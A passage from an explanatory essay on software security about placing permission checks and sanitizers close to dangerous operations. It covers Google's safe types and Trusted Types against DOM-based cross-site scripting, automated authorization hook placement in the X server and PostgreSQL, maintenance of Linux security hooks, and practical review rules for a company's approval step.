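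*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google applied the rule to all its code in JavaScript, the main language for programs that run in browsers. From early 2018, the compiler, which prepares the code for use, rejected direct uses of the dangerous operations. Google exempted existing code so that work could continue, and required a security expert's approval for new exemptions.

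In one product, outsiders reported ten bugs of this kind in the year before adoption, two during the year of adoption and one in the year after. Across Google, the share of these bugs found in old, exempted code rose even as the amount of that code shrank. That suggests the newer code was safer, although Google had no comparison group and the counts depend on how hard outsiders looked.

The rule also required little work once it was in place. By the end of 2020, Google had exempted less than 1% of its JavaScript files. Over five months early in the rollout, programmers asked for fewer than eight exemptions a week on average, while submitting around 10,000 JavaScript changes a week. Converting old code took more work. A few tens of programmers worked on the browser code of the product with the falling bug count, and they needed about a year to clean up most of it.

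Google still depends on a list, but the list contains guarded operations instead of paths. It is much shorter than a list of every path through Google's code, and it changes more slowly. Wang, Bangert and Kern compiled it by hand from the published web standards, and they admit that it may miss undocumented browser features. A programmer can also get past the compiler by disguising an object's type, but the researchers expect code reviewers to notice this.

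### Moving the check into the browser

*Trusted Types*, a web standard that grew out of this work, places the check in the browser. When a site turns it on, the browser rejects ordinary text at operations such as assigning to `innerHTML` and accepts only values produced by the site's *policies*, functions that turn text into trusted values, usually by sanitizing it. Because the browser checks each value just before using it, the check also covers code from outside libraries and can catch dangerous text that got past the compiler because its type was disguised.

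In *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting*, Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz describe making Angular, a popular framework for building websites, work with this check. They needed several ways of finding the code that the browser would refuse. They found 31 places by searching the source code, 13 by running applications, and two by running Angular's own tests, with some overlap. Four engineers and an intern worked on the project part-time for about six months, and spent much of that time learning how Angular worked. They also found and fixed a new vulnerability in Angular.

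The browser checks that a policy produced the value, but not that the policy makes the value safe. A site can define a "default" policy, which the browser applies to text that reaches a dangerous operation without going through any other policy. A default policy that sanitizes the text protects even the paths that everyone forgot. But a programmer under pressure to get rid of error messages might well write one that returns the text unchanged, which stops the errors and leaves the site no safer than before.

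The Angular team created a separate policy, with "unsafe-bypass" in its name, for developers who deliberately skip the framework's sanitizer. A site that enforces Trusted Types has to allow this policy explicitly, so a reviewer can find the exception by searching for that name.

According to PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019*, Google's engineers found no further bugs of this kind in several applications after turning on Trusted Types. That claim comes from Kotowicz, who worked on the project. He also said that programmers stop using risky patterns, and the article gives more weight to that benefit.

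Until recently, sites could not rely on every visitor's browser to enforce the check. Safari and the browsers based on Chromium already supported it when Frédéric Wang (2025) announced in *Intent to ship* that Firefox 148 would turn it on by default. Web platform features explorer's *February 2026 release notes* (2026) list it as newly available, which means that all major browser engines support it (web.dev, *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest*, 2026).

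Firefox 148 also has a `setHTML()` method, which sanitizes text as it inserts it. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) points out that a site can allow this method and block the unsafe ways of inserting page content. This would remove most of the paths and keep one with a built-in check.

### Placing checks automatically

Google could find its guarded operations in the web standards. Most programs have no such document, so someone has to decide which operations need a check. The X server manages windows, fonts and cursors for other programs on many Unix and Linux computers. Its code reads or writes potentially sensitive data in 9,133 places, and developers had put permission hooks in 201 of them.

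Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012), in *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, proposed a rule for deciding where hooks belong. A server typically holds objects for many users. If a request lets a user choose one of those objects, or choose what the server does with it, the server should check whether the user may make that choice. Their tool applies the rule in four steps:

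1. A programmer marks where requests enter the program, and the tool finds every variable that depends on a request.
2. The tool finds where the program uses one of these variables to pick an object from a collection, such as a list of windows. It treats the objects picked this way as sensitive.
3. It finds the branches where a request determines which code runs next.
4. It puts a hook on every choice that leads the program to read or change a sensitive object, then removes the hooks it doesn't need.

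The tool can remove a hook if every path to it passes through an earlier hook that has already authorized the same access. If every branch does the same thing to an object, one hook before the branches can replace the hooks on each branch. In the X server, this reduced the number of hooks from 1,382 to 532.

Muthukumaran and colleagues compared the results with the hooks that developers had placed by hand in one module of each program.

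| | X server | PostgreSQL (a database) |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks placed by developers | 201 | 325 |
| Hooks placed by the tool | 532 | 579 |
| Developers' hooks that the tool failed to match | 7 | 0 |

The tool placed more hooks than the developers did, mainly because it makes finer distinctions. Two functions in the X server can each change any of more than 20 fields of an object. The developers put one hook in each function, while the tool put one on each field. The extra hooks are useful only if some users should be able to change some fields but not others.

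In another case, the tool put a single hook inside the function that frees a resource, whereas the developers had put one in each piece of code that called the function. The single hook also covers any calls added later.

Three of the seven unmatched hooks protected objects that the code never used, and one concerned a global screen-saver variable. The other three covered requests to act on everything in a collection at once. A user who makes such a request doesn't choose a particular object, so there is no choice for the tool to check. These bulk operations, like the company's import, can do more damage than a request about one object. The researchers suggest closing this gap by treating everything in a collection as sensitive if users can pick any object from it.

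They argue that the tool's hook placement is complete if the tool traces requests correctly and the programmer has specified every place where requests enter and every way of picking an object. The prototype may fail the first condition, because it doesn't track when two names in a program refer to the same data. Matching the developers' hooks doesn't prove completeness, since the developers may have missed some.

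The paper also reports that programmers using the tool would have to examine 80 to 90% less of the program. It describes this as a reduction in effort, but nobody timed programmers doing the work.

### What a late check doesn't know

Checking too early can require more permission than a user needs. Muthukumaran and colleagues point out that if a server checks permission when it fetches an object, before it has determined what the user will do with it, the check has to cover every operation that could follow. Someone who only wanted to read the object would also need permission to change it.

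A check at the operation has exact information about what is about to happen, but may have little about who asked for it and why. The company's database receives only a command, which may come from an account that the whole website shares. Google's sanitizers similarly lack the context to determine which code embedded in page content is safe, so they remove all of it.

People need context even more than programs do. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. The company's approval step is a prescript, so it belongs on a page where the second employee can see what they are approving.

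A late refusal can also leave a task half done. The website might tell a customer by email that an account is closed before the database refuses to close it.

Systems with these problems need both an early check and a late one. The early check gathers the facts and makes the decision, and the late check verifies that a valid decision exists for this exact operation. Google's types carry the decision from the early check to the late one. In Kern's example, users can write a personal profile with fonts and links. The page would normally display this as plain text, so the server sanitizes the profile and labels it SafeHtml, and the label stays with it until the page displays it. The code that displays the profile can rely on the label without checking where the profile came from or how it became safe.

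If the company collects approvals on its pages and has the database check for them, each approval has to name the employee, the record and the operation.

### When a new feature adds a path

Adding the bulk-edit page changed the approval step's coverage, even though nobody had to change the step itself. Its tests would still have passed, and a reviewer who looked only at changes to its code would have seen nothing to review.

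*Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, 2002) raises the same concern about Linux. The kernel had 216 hooks by then, and developers who knew little about them would keep changing the surrounding code. The researchers had been using CQUAL and other tools to find misplaced hooks, and they proposed making these checks a routine part of building each new kernel version. The source-code analysis would add about ten minutes.

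Kernel developers would not have to study every warning. The tools would compare the results with warnings that experts had already classified, and ask for attention in four cases:

- A function that experts had marked as safe now contains a new sensitive operation.
- Somebody has changed a function that experts had labelled by hand.
- A variable that caused no warning before now causes one.
- A variable with an old warning can now reach the operation by a new, shorter path.

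In the kernel's file-system layer, about 30 of 250 variables caused warnings, many of them harmless. Comparing versions reduces the work these false alarms create, because once an expert has dismissed a warning, developers can ignore it until something relevant changes.

The group also wanted developers to test a running kernel, using a tool that recorded which permissions the kernel had checked before each operation. The tool had already exposed a missing check in an obscure system call. It sorted operations into categories by the permissions they required and left out line numbers, so moving a few lines of code would not raise an alarm. If an operation moved to a different category, someone would have to find out why. Parts of this second test still needed manual work, and the group considered false alarms the main remaining problem.

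Hooks in other programs have needed the same kind of upkeep. Muthukumaran and colleagues report that developers proposed hooks for the X server in 2003, deployed them in 2007 and later had to add more. Version 1.5 added hooks for certain kinds of object that had none in version 1.4. A tool that works out hook placements from the source code could run again on each version and show what had changed, although the researchers compared placements with existing hooks, not between versions.

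Google's compiler handles change more simply. When the security team bans another operation, the compiler exempts the code that already uses it and rejects any new use unless an expert agrees to it. The old code can wait until somebody has time to fix it. The number of exempted files fell even as the team banned more operations.

### Two rules for reviewers

A company without such tools can get much of the benefit from two rules:

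- When adding a guard, search for everything that reaches the guarded operation.
- When adding a *caller* (a piece of code that triggers the guarded operation, directly or through other code), identify the check that covers it.

The rule about guards applies once, when somebody builds the approval step. The programmer would search the company's code for every database command that can remove or change a record, and check which database accounts have permission to run them. These checks would have found the merge page, the import and the support script before anyone relied on the approval.

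The rule about callers applies to every later feature, so the programmer of the bulk-edit page would have to write down which check covers the page. Because "the database approval" is a plausible but wrong answer, the programmer should also try the operation without an approval and see whether the database refuses it.

Kern found that even moderate-sized projects need to enforce such rules automatically, because otherwise violations gradually appear. A simple tool can do this. Attack & Defense's *finding and fixing dom based xss with static analysis* (2021) describes one for Firefox that scans code for assignments to `innerHTML` and accepts them if the text passes through a known sanitizer. The tool doesn't trace where the text came from, and it depends on the sanitizer being good.

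A caller search misses some things a full map would include. Searching for commands that remove records would lead the programmer to the nightly purge, but they might stop there and never consider who can shorten the retention period. The search also doesn't cover the backups.

The search might take an afternoon, while a full map could take several people a week, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The extra work makes sense if the harm is serious and nobody can undo it, especially if someone might cause it on purpose or if it depends on several events happening together. For a harm that people would quickly notice and could easily repair, a caller search is usually enough. The company might divide its own harms like this:

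| Harm | Why it matters | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's record is permanently lost | Nobody can restore it, and a dishonest employee might want it gone | Full map |
| Thousands of invoices go to a stranger | Nobody can take the information back | Full map |
| A record disappears from the website but stays in the database | Staff can put it back once someone notices | Caller search |
| A customer gets the same newsletter twice | It is only annoying | Caller search |

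When it is unclear whether a harm needs a full map, the company can start with a caller search. The reviewers can reasonably stop if the search finds only the callers that everybody expected. A caller that surprises the people who built the system shows that they understand it less well than they thought, and they should make the full map.
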